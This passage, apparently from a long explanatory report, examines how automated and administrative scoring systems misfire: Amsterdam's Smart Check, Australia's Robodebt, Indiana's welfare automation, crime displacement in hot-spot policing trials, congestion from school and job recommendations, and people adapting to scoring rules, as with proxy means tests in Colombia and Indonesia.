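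On the same applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that reweighting had widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and worsened an existing bias against full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

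In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications over several months. The model flagged more applicants than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Both biases had reversed and now matched the caseworkers' biases.

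There were too many flags probably because the city set the cut-off too low. More than half of the cases in the training data carried the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could easily have raised the cut-off. The reversal is harder to explain, because although reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality, the city did not try to adjust for gender.

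Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean that 80 men and 98 women were wrongly flagged, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the numbers would be 240 and 293, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The project team wanted about another year to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

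Smart Check's failure shows that a correction that works on past applicants may not work on new ones. It is not evidence of a feedback loop, because Smart Check never ran long enough for the city to retrain it on the applicants it had selected.

### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than a risk score to identify possible welfare overpayments. The government divided each person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits and treated any shortfall in the reported income as a sign of overpayment.

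Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. A simplified benefit system pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. The student is therefore entitled to the full A$600 each time.

The tax office recorded A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. With that income, the payment would have been only A$400. The computer therefore calculates an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills the student A$2,600, none of which the student owes.

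Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but few recipients did. According to ANU Reporter, Professor Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission into the scheme and found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable earnings. Many people also received benefits for only part of the year. In an article for Austaxpolicy, Whiteford wrote that governments had changed social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, the kind of work for which averaging is least reliable.

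The law required officials to use a person's actual earnings in each fortnight. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, recipients instead had to disprove an alleged debt, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The department had the power to obtain those documents itself. Someone who had lost their payslips might pay a debt that did not exist, and the payment would look like the recovery of a real one.

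The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, as The New Daily (2023) reported. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

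Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, wrote in the preface to its July 2023 report that she had expected to learn how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became part of a government scheme, but was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reported that a sealed chapter recommended referring several people for civil or criminal prosecution.

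The government was still compensating victims in 2026. A further settlement, the largest in an Australian class action, was approved in June. By then the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is more than all the debts it had raised. In September, parliament passed a law exempting the payouts, which cover about 125,000 people, from income tests and tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* and OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without the exemption, compensation for wrongful debts could have reduced people's current benefits.

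### Indiana's automated welfare offices

While Robodebt pursued people for money they had already received, automation in Indiana made it harder to obtain and keep benefits. In 2006 the state awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernise its welfare administration, and from October 2007 online forms and call centres replaced local caseworkers. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, measured the effect on SNAP, which helps people buy food; TANF, which gives cash to poor families with children; and Medicaid, which pays for health care.

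Previously, each family had a caseworker who guided it through the forms. Under the new system, claimants spoke to a different operator each time they called, and some calls went unanswered. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the denial notice did not say what the mistake was. By early 2009 the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents. One woman lost her benefits because she missed a telephone interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she called to explain.

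The state halted the expansion in January 2009, when the system had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties. Wu and Meyer could therefore compare enrolment changes in those counties with changes in the rest, excluding the two most populous. SNAP enrolment had followed nearly the same path in both groups for 18 years before automation, so a sudden gap afterwards is strong evidence that automation caused it.

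| Programme | Enrolment gap after one year | Average gap over three years | Gap after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | −15% | −10% | −3% (not statistically significant) |
| TANF | −24% | −19% | None |
| Medicaid | −4% | −3% (marginal) | −2% |

Indiana cancelled the contract in December 2009, so the last column shows outcomes about four years after the system ended. The Medicaid estimates are the least certain. The short-run effect is no longer statistically significant after allowing for correlated outcomes among counties in the same region.

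TANF recipients had to renew their claims every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year. To test whether the paperwork or the type of recipient explained the different losses, Wu and Meyer studied people who had been receiving TANF, SNAP and Medicaid before automation. Over three years, automation reduced this group's TANF enrolment by 11.5% and SNAP enrolment by 4.2%, but had almost no effect on Medicaid enrolment. Because the same people were in all three programs, the renewal rules probably explain most of the difference.

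Economists have long debated whether paperwork helps direct benefits to the people who need them most by discouraging better-off people from applying. Wu and Meyer found that it did for new claims but not for renewals. People who joined SNAP in the automated counties had past incomes 8.9% lower than those who joined in other counties, which suggests that some better-off people did not apply. But people who left SNAP in the automated counties also had past incomes 7.9% lower than those who left elsewhere, and they were more likely to be disabled.

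Enrolment figures alone cannot show how many of the lost claimants were still eligible, and some surely were not. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) provides cleaner evidence by comparing SNAP recipients whose renewal interviews were scheduled earlier with those whose interviews were scheduled later. Eligibility does not depend on the interview date, but a later date leaves less time to reschedule a missed interview. Later dates reduced successful renewals by 22%. Most of the people affected soon re-enrolled, but a quarter were off SNAP for more than a year. A working-paper version put the average loss at $600 in the following year.

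There is less evidence about people who never apply because they fear an investigation. In the Danish research, one interviewee compared being investigated for benefit fraud to "sitting at the end of the gun", but the study did not measure whether this fear stopped anyone from claiming.

### How lost claimants disappear from the data

The records an agency normally uses to judge its performance don't include claimants who have left. Suppose 1,000 people receive a benefit and 100 of them are not entitled to it. A new document check removes 60 of those 100, along with 90 entitled people who miss a deadline. The caseload falls to 850, and the share of claims that are wrong falls from 10% to 4.7%. The agency's records show lower spending and fewer errors, but 60% of the 150 people it removed were entitled to the money.

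Average need can mislead in the same way. In a hypothetical caseload of 100 households, 20 have no income, 60 have $10,000 a year and 20 have $20,000, for an average of $10,000. If a burdensome process drives out five of the poorest households and 15 of the richest, the average falls to $8,750. The programme now appears better targeted at the poor, although a quarter of the poorest households have lost their benefits.

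In Indiana, the people still on SNAP in the automated counties had 2.8% lower past incomes than recipients elsewhere, and a higher rate of disability. Anyone who looked only at current recipients would have concluded that automation had improved targeting. Wu and Meyer could see that people had lost benefits because they had monthly records of who joined and left the program, linked to tax data.

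Speed targets can also hide losses. Indiana's call-centre workers sometimes recommended denying an application prematurely because they were behind and wanted to appear on time. The applicant then had to reapply or appeal, which could take months.

These records can also distort a fraud score. If an agency records a missed interview as a violation, a model trained on its files will learn to recognise people likely to miss interviews, including those who are ill or don't read the official language well. The agency will then investigate more people like them, and some will miss their interviews too. None of the studies of Rotterdam, Amsterdam or Indiana tested for this loop.

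### The case for automated checks

Rotterdam's random checks found some violation in about one case in five, and the city argues that finding changes in people's circumstances early spares them a larger repayment later. No city can investigate everyone thoroughly. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited the home of every applicant, which was expensive, and intrusive for people who had done nothing wrong. A score twice as accurate as random selection would let a city find the same number of violations with half as many investigations.

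The alternative to a score is often a caseworker's judgement, which may have biases that nobody has measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that by ending the pilot, the city chose to return to a process that its own test had found biased. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

This is a good argument for testing human and automated selection by the same standard, but a weak defence of the systems governments have used. Rotterdam's system was only modestly better than chance, and Smart Check was no better than the caseworkers. Before automation, Indiana's SNAP error rates were only slightly above the national average and lower than those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan, although the governor had complained of high error rates and fraud.

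Checks can also cost more than they save. Unrath studied the quarterly reports that SNAP recipients had to file and concluded that abolishing them improved social welfare overall. The reports mostly deterred better-off people, but the benefit of this targeting was smaller than the cost of running the checks.

De Zwart has asked why Amsterdam does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. If the city trained such a tool only on its own claimants, it would have the same blind spot as a fraud score, because the data would not include the people it was meant to find.

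## When an intervention moves a problem elsewhere

Claimants who lose a benefit disappear from the welfare agency's records. When a patrol displaces a burglary to the next street, the police still record it, but evaluators can miss it or even count it as evidence that the patrol worked.

### Direct effects plus spillovers

The total effect of an intervention is its direct effect on the places or people treated plus all its spillovers onto others. Suppose police step up patrols on 100 streets and crime falls by 2 on each. Some of the offenders move to 400 nearby streets, where crime rises by 0.4 each:

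total effect = 100 × (−2) + 400 × 0.4 = −200 + 160 = −40

Evaluators often use similar streets nearby to estimate what would have happened without the patrols. Here crime fell by 2 on each treated street and rose by 0.4 on each neighbouring street, a difference of 2.4. Over 100 treated streets, this gives an estimated effect of −240 crimes, six times the true effect. The estimate is too large because the evaluator assumes that, without the patrols, crime would have risen on the treated streets as it did on their neighbours, when the patrols caused that rise.

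| Change on each nearby street | Direct effect | Spillovers | Total effect | Estimate from comparing with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.4 | −200 | +160 | −40 | −240 |
| None | −200 | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| Falls by 0.4 | −200 | −160 | −360 | −160 |

The comparison ranks the three cases in reverse order. It makes patrols look most effective when they mostly move crime elsewhere, and least effective when they also protect the surrounding streets.

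Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that treating one street changes the outcome on another. Choosing the treated streets at random does not remove it, because offenders can move to the untreated ones. Comparing treated streets with distant ones gives a better estimate of the direct effect, but evaluators still have to measure spillovers separately, and these can be very hard to detect.

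In an example the economist Santiago Tobón gives in an interview for Méndez Beck's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, police treat 50 hot spots that had 10 crimes each, and crime there vanishes. Each hot spot's 10 crimes spread evenly across its 20 neighbouring streets, so each of those streets gains half a crime and the total does not change. The fall of 10 is easy to detect, but the rise of 0.5 may well not be statistically significant, so researchers could wrongly conclude that no crime moved.

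A smaller study would be even less likely to detect displacement. Suppose it covers 30 such hot spots, their 600 neighbouring streets and 600 distant streets for comparison, and that crime counts on the untreated streets have a standard deviation of 5. If the patrols prevented 300 crimes in the hot spots, the 95% confidence interval for the spillovers would run from about 40 fewer crimes to 640 more. These data would be compatible with no displacement or with twice as many new crimes as the patrols prevented.

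### The Bogotá experiment

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green, Tobón and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Bogotá, Colombia, that was large enough to look for small spillovers. For eight months in 2016, the city doubled patrols and improved services on high-crime streets. The trial tested ordinary hot-spot policing, not an algorithm. The researchers and the police used crime maps and the advice of local police to pick 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. A lottery then decided what each segment received, and no software updated the list from day to day.

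Officers increased their patrol time on 756 street segments from 92 to 169 minutes a day. City crews were supposed to repair lights, collect rubbish and clean off graffiti on 201 segments, 75 of which also got the extra patrols. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) included an early version of the study in their review, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, and reported that the crews made little visible difference.

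The city hired no new officers. Each patrol area had about 130 segments, and officers doubled their time on two of them. Location data, recorded every 30 seconds, confirmed that patrols elsewhere hardly changed, so reduced patrols were unlikely to explain a rise in crime nearby.

To deal with interference, the researchers sorted the untreated segments by distance from the nearest treated one: under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and farther away. They also tracked 77,848 segments outside the lottery but within 250 metres of a segment in it. Streets in the crowded centre would be close to a treated street in almost any draw, while isolated streets rarely would, so the near and far groups differed for reasons unrelated to the patrols. To account for this, the researchers weighted segments by their chance of landing in each group. Standard formulas also overstated the precision of the results,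 so the researchers simulated the lottery many times to see how often chance alone would produce effects as large as those they found.

Extra patrols might also lead residents to report more crime. A survey of about 24,000 people gave no sign of this.

The fullest figures are in Blattman, Green and colleagues' 2019 draft of *Place-based interventions at scale*:

| Reported crimes over eight months | Estimated change |
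|---|---|
| All crime on treated streets | −100 |
| All crime, treated and nearby streets together | about +800 (2% of the city's total) |
| Property crime, treated and nearby streets together | +990 |
| Violent crime, treated and nearby streets together | −177 |

The first estimate is not statistically significant, and the 90% confidence interval for the second includes zero. The estimated effects on property and violent crime did differ significantly from each other. About 900 additional crimes spread over the 77,848 nearby segments would be one for every 86 segments in eight months, too few for residents to notice.

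The trial is much better evidence against a large benefit than for an increase in crime. In the published article, the researchers conclude that the two interventions together did not reduce total crime by more than 2%, which is disappointing given that patrol time doubled on the streets that most needed it.

Segments that received both patrols and services had 57% fewer reported crimes, a statistically significant fall. But there were only 75 of these segments, they happened to have more crime to begin with, and the result did not hold under other estimation methods.

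### How the conclusions changed between drafts

The finding on violent crime changed between drafts, while the finding on property crime stayed much the same. In July 2017, *State building in the city*, by Blattman, Green and colleagues, reported that the interventions appeared to deter violent crime, especially murders and rapes. The estimated reduction of 97 homicides and sexual assaults was not statistically significant. Three months later, in *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?* (2017), they called the effect ambiguous because it appeared in only some versions of the analysis.

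The 2019 draft put the reduction at 60 homicides and sexual assaults, which its abstract gives as 5% and its main text as 1%. The 5% is more likely to be right, since the October 2017 draft equated nearly 100 such crimes with 8%. The abstract of the 2021 article does not mention homicides, though in the interview Tobón still spoke of a possible 5% fall.

Adding up crimes gives a stolen phone the same weight as a murder. A mayor might accept 990 more property crimes in return for 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. The evidence for that reduction is too weak to base a policy on, but it would be a good reason to repeat the trial.

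### Medellín and the reviews

Collazos, García and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment*, identified 967 hot spots in Medellín, Colombia, and randomly chose 384 for six months of extra patrols. Car thefts fell in those 384 hot spots, and the researchers found no displacement. Car thefts also fell in nearby hot spots, and assaults fell on nearby streets that were not hot spots. The researchers estimated that car thefts fell by about 11% across the city.

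The extra patrols had no direct effect on other crimes. A patrol that deters no crime can't displace any, so the Medellín result is mainly informative about car theft. The 2019 Bogotá draft describes an earlier version of the Medellín study more cautiously, citing small direct effects, no evidence of beneficial spillovers, and a margin of error wide enough to include harmful ones.

Most research on hot-spot policing suggests that its benefits spread to surrounding areas, which criminologists call diffusion. Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies, 51 of them American, containing 78 tests. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. In the 46 tests that measured spillovers, benefits were more likely than harm to spread.

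Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) pooled 16 studies of focused policing in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*. Crime fell in the treated areas and tended to fall in the surrounding areas too, though the surrounding change was not statistically significant. An earlier review by two of the same authors covered 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, cameras and street closures. It found displacement of crime in 26% of 574 observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

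These reviews are good evidence that displacement is not inevitable, but weaker evidence that it is rare, because most of the studies were small. According to Blattman and colleagues, the median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some researchers looked for displacement only one or two blocks away or only after the extra patrols had ended. Among nine studies with more than 15 control areas, six pointed to diffusion and three to displacement. If the direction were a matter of chance, a split at least that favourable to diffusion would occur about a quarter of the time. Jabri's finding of no displacement around PredPol's boxes is similarly limited, since it covered only the eight boxes next to each one.

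### Why crime might move in one city and not another

Motive may explain the difference between property and violent crime in the trial. Somebody who steals for a living still needs money if a patrol car is parked on the usual street. But if a patrol prevents a fight outside a bar, the two people may not look for another place to have it. Bogotá's government attributed 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 to fights. Other research that Blattman and colleagues cite also fits this explanation. Mexican drug traffickers moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and drunk drivers in India took other routes to avoid police checkpoints.

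Motive cannot be the whole explanation, however, because car theft in Medellín is also committed for gain and did not appear to move. Tobón suggests that such crimes will stay put if there are few profitable places and the profits cannot move with the offender. A thief who works outside a particular nightclub may find little worth stealing three streets away. Crime may also fall overall if offenders respond strongly to the risk of arrest, but he thinks this requires a swift and effective justice system.

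The predictability of patrols may also matter. Bowers and colleagues explain diffusion partly by offenders' uncertainty. Offenders who hear that police have become more active, but do not know exactly where, may avoid the whole neighbourhood. J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia* gives the schedule of the extra patrols there: three visits by day and three by night near bars and nightclubs, and five by day and one by night elsewhere. The patrols concentrated on the same streets for eight months, so an observant thief could have learned which ones to avoid.

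The Bogotá trial did not compare predictable patrols with unpredictable ones, so this is only a plausible guess. If the guess is right, software that marks the same blocks week after week will also make displacement easier, and HunchLab's slightly random choice of blocks could have made displacement harder.

### When everyone gets the same good advice

Displacement can also happen outside crime and policing. A clear road jams once a navigation service recommends it. School places and jobs can become congested in the same way, because advice that is correct for each person separately may be wrong when many people follow it.

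Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with New York City's school authority in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*. Pupils there rank high-school programmes from a list of more than 900, and a central algorithm assigns each pupil to one. Since the 2024–25 admissions round, the city has shown applicants their predicted chance of an offer from each programme, labelling it "high" if it is at least 99%.

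A programme might have 20 places left over and 200 nearby pupils, any one of whom would get in if nobody else changed their application. All 200 therefore see "High". If the city recommends the programme to all of them and a fifth apply, 40 pupils compete for 20 places and half are rejected. The prediction is self-negating because it was accurate only until people acted on it. At that application rate, the city could avoid the problem by recommending the programme to no more than 100 pupils (20 ÷ 0.2).

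Some programmes have no spare places, but a pupil with high grades may still see "High" because the programme will admit that pupil ahead of somebody else. A successful recommendation then gives one pupil a place that another would have had. This may be what a city wants if the first pupil comes from a school that has rarely sent anyone to such programmes, but it does not create more good places.

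The researchers simulated a simple recommender on data from the 2024–25 round. It showed pupils from selected middle schools every nearby, high-performing programme for which they had a "High" rating. As more pupils followed the advice, acceptance rates dropped steeply. The tool was meant to reduce inequality, but the pupils who most needed it, those with the fewest good programmes nearby, fared worst because they all applied to the same few. Giving every pupil at a school the same list, as earlier programmes in the city had done, caused even more congestion in the simulation.

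Their solution first uses past applications to simulate how many recommendations each programme can absorb, and sets a cap. It then distributes the recommendations among eligible pupils within those caps. In the simulations, the caps were meant to keep acceptance rates at 80% or more, well below the 99% that "High" is meant to indicate. The capped system produced about as much overall benefit as the uncapped one, because recommendations beyond the cap mostly led to rejections.

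In the 2025–26 round they tested the capped recommendations in a randomised trial:

| | Received recommendations (444 pupils) | Did not (822 pupils) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to a programme selected for them | 16.4% | 10.5% | 0.011 |
| Got a place at one | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.071 |

For the control group, "recommended programmes" are those the system would have recommended. The evidence is fairly clear for an effect on applications but only suggestive for an effect on places, which amounts to about 10 additional pupils. No pupil in the treatment group was rejected by a recommended programme. Those who applied to one but did not get a place there got into a programme they had ranked higher.

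The lack of rejections is encouraging, but it is little evidence that the caps were necessary. Only about 73 pupils in the treatment group applied to a recommended programme, which may have been too few to cause congestion even without caps. The evidence that uncapped advice would fail comes from the simulations, which depend on assumptions about how many pupils would follow the advice. Chiang and colleagues cite some evidence from use elsewhere, including a 2026 study by Neilson that documented congestion from information and recommendation tools in Chile's school choice system.

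### Help with finding a job

Job-search programmes face the same problem as the street patrols. Suppose 100 people in a town want work and there are 50 vacancies, all of which will be filled. A programme coaches 50 of the job seekers, and 30 of them find work, compared with 20 of the other 50. The coached group's employment rate is 20 percentage points higher, but 50 people would have found jobs without the programme too. If it coached all 100, the advantage would vanish.

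Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues looked for this effect in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). Private agencies, not software, gave intensive help to young, educated job seekers. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible people to be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), then randomly chose the individuals. They could then compare people who missed out in areas with the programme to similar people in areas without it.

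After eight months, job seekers who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who had not. But the advantage was temporary, and it came partly by reducing the job prospects of eligible people who were not offered help, particularly where jobs were scarce. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. An ordinary trial comparing helped and unhelped people in the same towns would have made it look successful.

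The same limit can apply to online advice. In a trial by Altmann and colleagues (2026), which Chiang and colleagues summarise, online job-search advice raised employment and earnings, but the gains shrank as more people received it. Behaghel and colleagues (2024) tried another approach with French public employment services, designing job recommendations that take congestion into account.

Capping recommendations is harder for jobs than for schools. New York's school authority runs the matching algorithm itself, so it can simulate the result of any set of applications, and the main unknown is how many pupils will follow the advice. The operators of a job site do not know how employers will choose among applicants, or how many people are applying through other channels. But the number of jobs is less fixed than the number of school places. If better applications help employers fill posts that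 would otherwise stay empty, some people who get jobs through the advice will not be taking them from anyone else.

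## How people adapt to the rule that scores them

People adapt to the rule that scores them when they rewrite a job application to suit a company's screening software, or hide their household's motorbike from a proxy means test. Computer scientists call the institution's side of this problem strategic classification. The institution has to choose a rule knowing that people may change what the rule measures if doing so is easy enough.

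### The rule and the response

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Children tend to do better at school if their parents own many books, so the number of books at home would be a useful input. But parents who knew the school used it could buy many books and never read them.

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game with two moves. First the institution publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features x. Each person can then change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and chooses the x′ that maximises

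value of the decision at x′ − c(x, x′)

A person adapts only if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance that is worth the effort or expense. The institution wants to judge people on their original features, so it accounts for their response when choosing its rule.

Suppose a scholarship is meant for people whose true score is at least 50. It is worth 10 to anyone who gets it, and each extra point costs 1 in coaching that teaches nothing useful. Applicants will therefore buy up to 10 points if they need them to pass, assuming they go ahead when they would just break even. There is one applicant at every whole score from 0 to 99, so 50 are qualified. If the pass mark is 50, everyone with a true score of at least 40 passes, including ten unqualified people. If the institution raises the mark to 60, only the 50 qualified applicants pass, but those with true scores from 50 to 59 have to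 buy coaching.

| Pass mark | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people rejected | Average cost of passing for a qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 65 | 0 | 5 | 2.40 |

Applicants spend a total of 55 on coaching at every one of these marks. Raising the mark changes who spends it.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the quantity in the last column as the social burden of a rule, which is the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they choose to do so. Milli and colleagues proved that if it costs more to climb further, an institution can become more accurate than it would be with the ordinary pass mark only by increasing the social burden. A mark of 65 is worse than 60 for everyone, but between 50 and 60 the institution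 must choose between greater accuracy and a lower social burden. After a natural disaster, for example, people who need aid lack the resources to adapt to a demanding rule, but false claims use up scarce supplies. Milli and colleagues recommend an intermediate threshold.

With many features, the best rule can be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases where each state has its own price, so that going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the additional books. For arbitrary costs, they proved that even a good approximation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can find one quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally optimal rule, one that no small change would improve, can be hard to compute.

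### When adapting costs some people more

The pass mark of 60 worked because each point was equally hard for everyone to gain. Suppose a second group of 100 applicants has the same range of scores, but each point is twice as hard for its members to gain because they have less money or free time. They can climb only five points, so a mark of 60 excludes the group's qualified applicants who score 50 to 54. A mark of 55 is right for this group but lets in five unqualified people from the first. At 57, the institution accepts three unqualified people from the first group and rejects two qualified people from the second. No single mark is right for both groups, and an institution can seldom set separate marks, especially if the law protects the groups.

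Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) showed in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that whenever adapting is easier for one group than another, that group gets the mistaken acceptances and the other gets the mistaken rejections. Their main example is the SAT, an American college admissions test for which families with money can buy preparation courses and repeat attempts.

Hu and colleagues found that subsidising the group with the higher costs, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. Suppose, in the scholarship example, that the institution considers a wrongful rejection the worse mistake and therefore sets the mark at 55. A subsidy then cuts the second group's cost to 1 a point. The institution gains, because it can now raise the mark to 60 and select perfectly in both groups. It accepts the same people from the second group as before, but the average cost to a qualified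 person in that group rises from 0.60 to 1.10, even with the subsidy. The first group also pays more, and its five unqualified applicants lose their places.

This result depends on subsidising effort that has no value in itself. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) instead analyses subsidies for real improvement that leave the cost of manipulation unchanged. In its model, the gap between the groups' costs shrinks towards zero as the subsidy grows.

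Groups can also bear unequal burdens when raising a score by a point is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If a lender raises its threshold to guard against people inflating their scores, reliable Black borrowers therefore have to raise their scores by more, on average, than reliable white borrowers. The score gap comes from real data, but the study assumed how hard it is to raise a score by a point, so it does not measure the actual burden on borrowers.

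### Gaming and real improvement

Applicants could have spent their money on lessons that made them better students instead of on gaming the rule. A rule whose scores nobody can influence would prevent gaming, but it would also give applicants no reason to improve.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) consider a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. A student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 5 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 5 to the homework alone. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it more than studying does. If the two scores count equally, an hour of study adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 2.5, so the student studies. Studying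 is the best choice for any weight on the test between 40% and 60%.

If an hour of study added only 2 points to each score, no weighting would get students to study, because a student could gain 2.5 points on both by splitting the hour between cheating and copying. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in general, a teacher can encourage a kind of effort if and only if students can't swap it for unwanted effort that does better on the measured features. They also proved that if any sensible rule can encourage the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

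The teacher in this example knows that studying causes learning. A school that counts books does not know whether owning them helps children learn or is just more common among parents who read. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that designing a rule that succeeds in encouraging improvement requires solving a causal problem of this kind. Accurate prediction isn't enough, because a feature can predict an outcome well without affecting it.

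The choice between gaming and improvement also depends on where a person stands. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the threshold take a chance on cheap manipulation, which may fail, over improvement that is certain but expensive. Repeated assessment pushes the other way, because improvement lasts. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) gives the effective cost of improvement as

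(1 − patience × retention) × cost of improving once

Patience is the weight a person puts on the next round, and retention is the share of an improvement that survives until then. If both are 0.8, an improvement that takes 3 units of effort effectively takes 1.08. Gaming that takes 2 units would be the better choice in a single round, but a suitable rule could make improvement the better choice over many rounds.

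Some adaptation is neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks on a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The tool counts past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing, so parents who fear a high score may avoid help they need.

### Colombia: scores that stopped at the cut-off

In the 1990s, Colombia introduced a proxy means test to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and other benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover looked for signs of manipulation in the scores.

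The method assumes that poverty varies smoothly. If about 1,000 households would normally get each score near the cut-off, honest scoring should not put 1,300 just below it and 700 just above. Such a jump would suggest that about 300 scores had been changed from just above the cut-off to just below it.

Camacho and Conover found that interviews initially increased around local elections, which suggests that politicians were timing them to win votes. After the government released the algorithm to local officials, a sharp break appeared in the scores exactly at the eligibility threshold, and some households had their scores lowered directly. The 2011 article's abstract, reproduced in Hamilton College's *Conover Publishes Paper*, calls this "corrupt behavior". According to a footnote in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), the manipulation was equivalent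 to 7% of the National Health and Social Security budget.

It is hard to think of another reason for a break at that exact score, although this was not an experiment and something else could have changed when the algorithm came out. It is less clear who was responsible for each altered record. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of households hiding assets or borrowing and lending children, but only somebody who knew the formula could reliably place a household just under the cutoff.

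### Indonesia: televisions that people stopped mentioning

Indonesia keeps its formula secret, but every household can see which questions the interviewer asks. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the questions alone change behaviour. A test based on assets could work like a tax on owning them. England and Scotland once taxed windows as a sign of wealth, and people boarded them up. A household that fully understood the Indonesian test would face an implied tax of about 15% on its consumption.

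The researchers worked with the government on the 2015 census of the poor, which covered 25 million households. They randomly assigned different versions of the questionnaire to the country's 34 provinces. Half the provinces got a question about flat-screen televisions, and the other half got one about the number of rooms. A second random draw assigned each province a question about either mobile-phone SIM cards or modern toilets. The government did not use any of the new questions in its formula, but households had no way of knowing this. Households also had good reason to expect the questions again, since 26 of the 29 asset questions in the previous census had reappeared unchanged.

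About six months after the census, a separate national survey asked households what they owned. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 15% less likely to report having a flat-screen set. After another year the difference had disappeared. Answers about rooms, toilets and SIM cards never changed detectably.

Retailers' records showed no fall in television sales. The researchers estimate that at least 96% of the drop in reported televisions came from people telling interviewers they owned fewer than they did. They also found no drop in the number of active SIM cards, although that estimate is less precise.

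The survey did not affect eligibility for benefits, so the households that hid their televisions gained nothing. But governments use such surveys to measure poverty and to derive the weights in their formulas. If people also conceal assets in those surveys, a test can distort its own data even when what people own hasn't changed.

The study added one or two questions to a form that already covered dozens of household characteristics, and no household could tell how much owning a television affected its score. The study therefore does not show that families would ignore a test they understood.

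### Kenya: paying people to look rich

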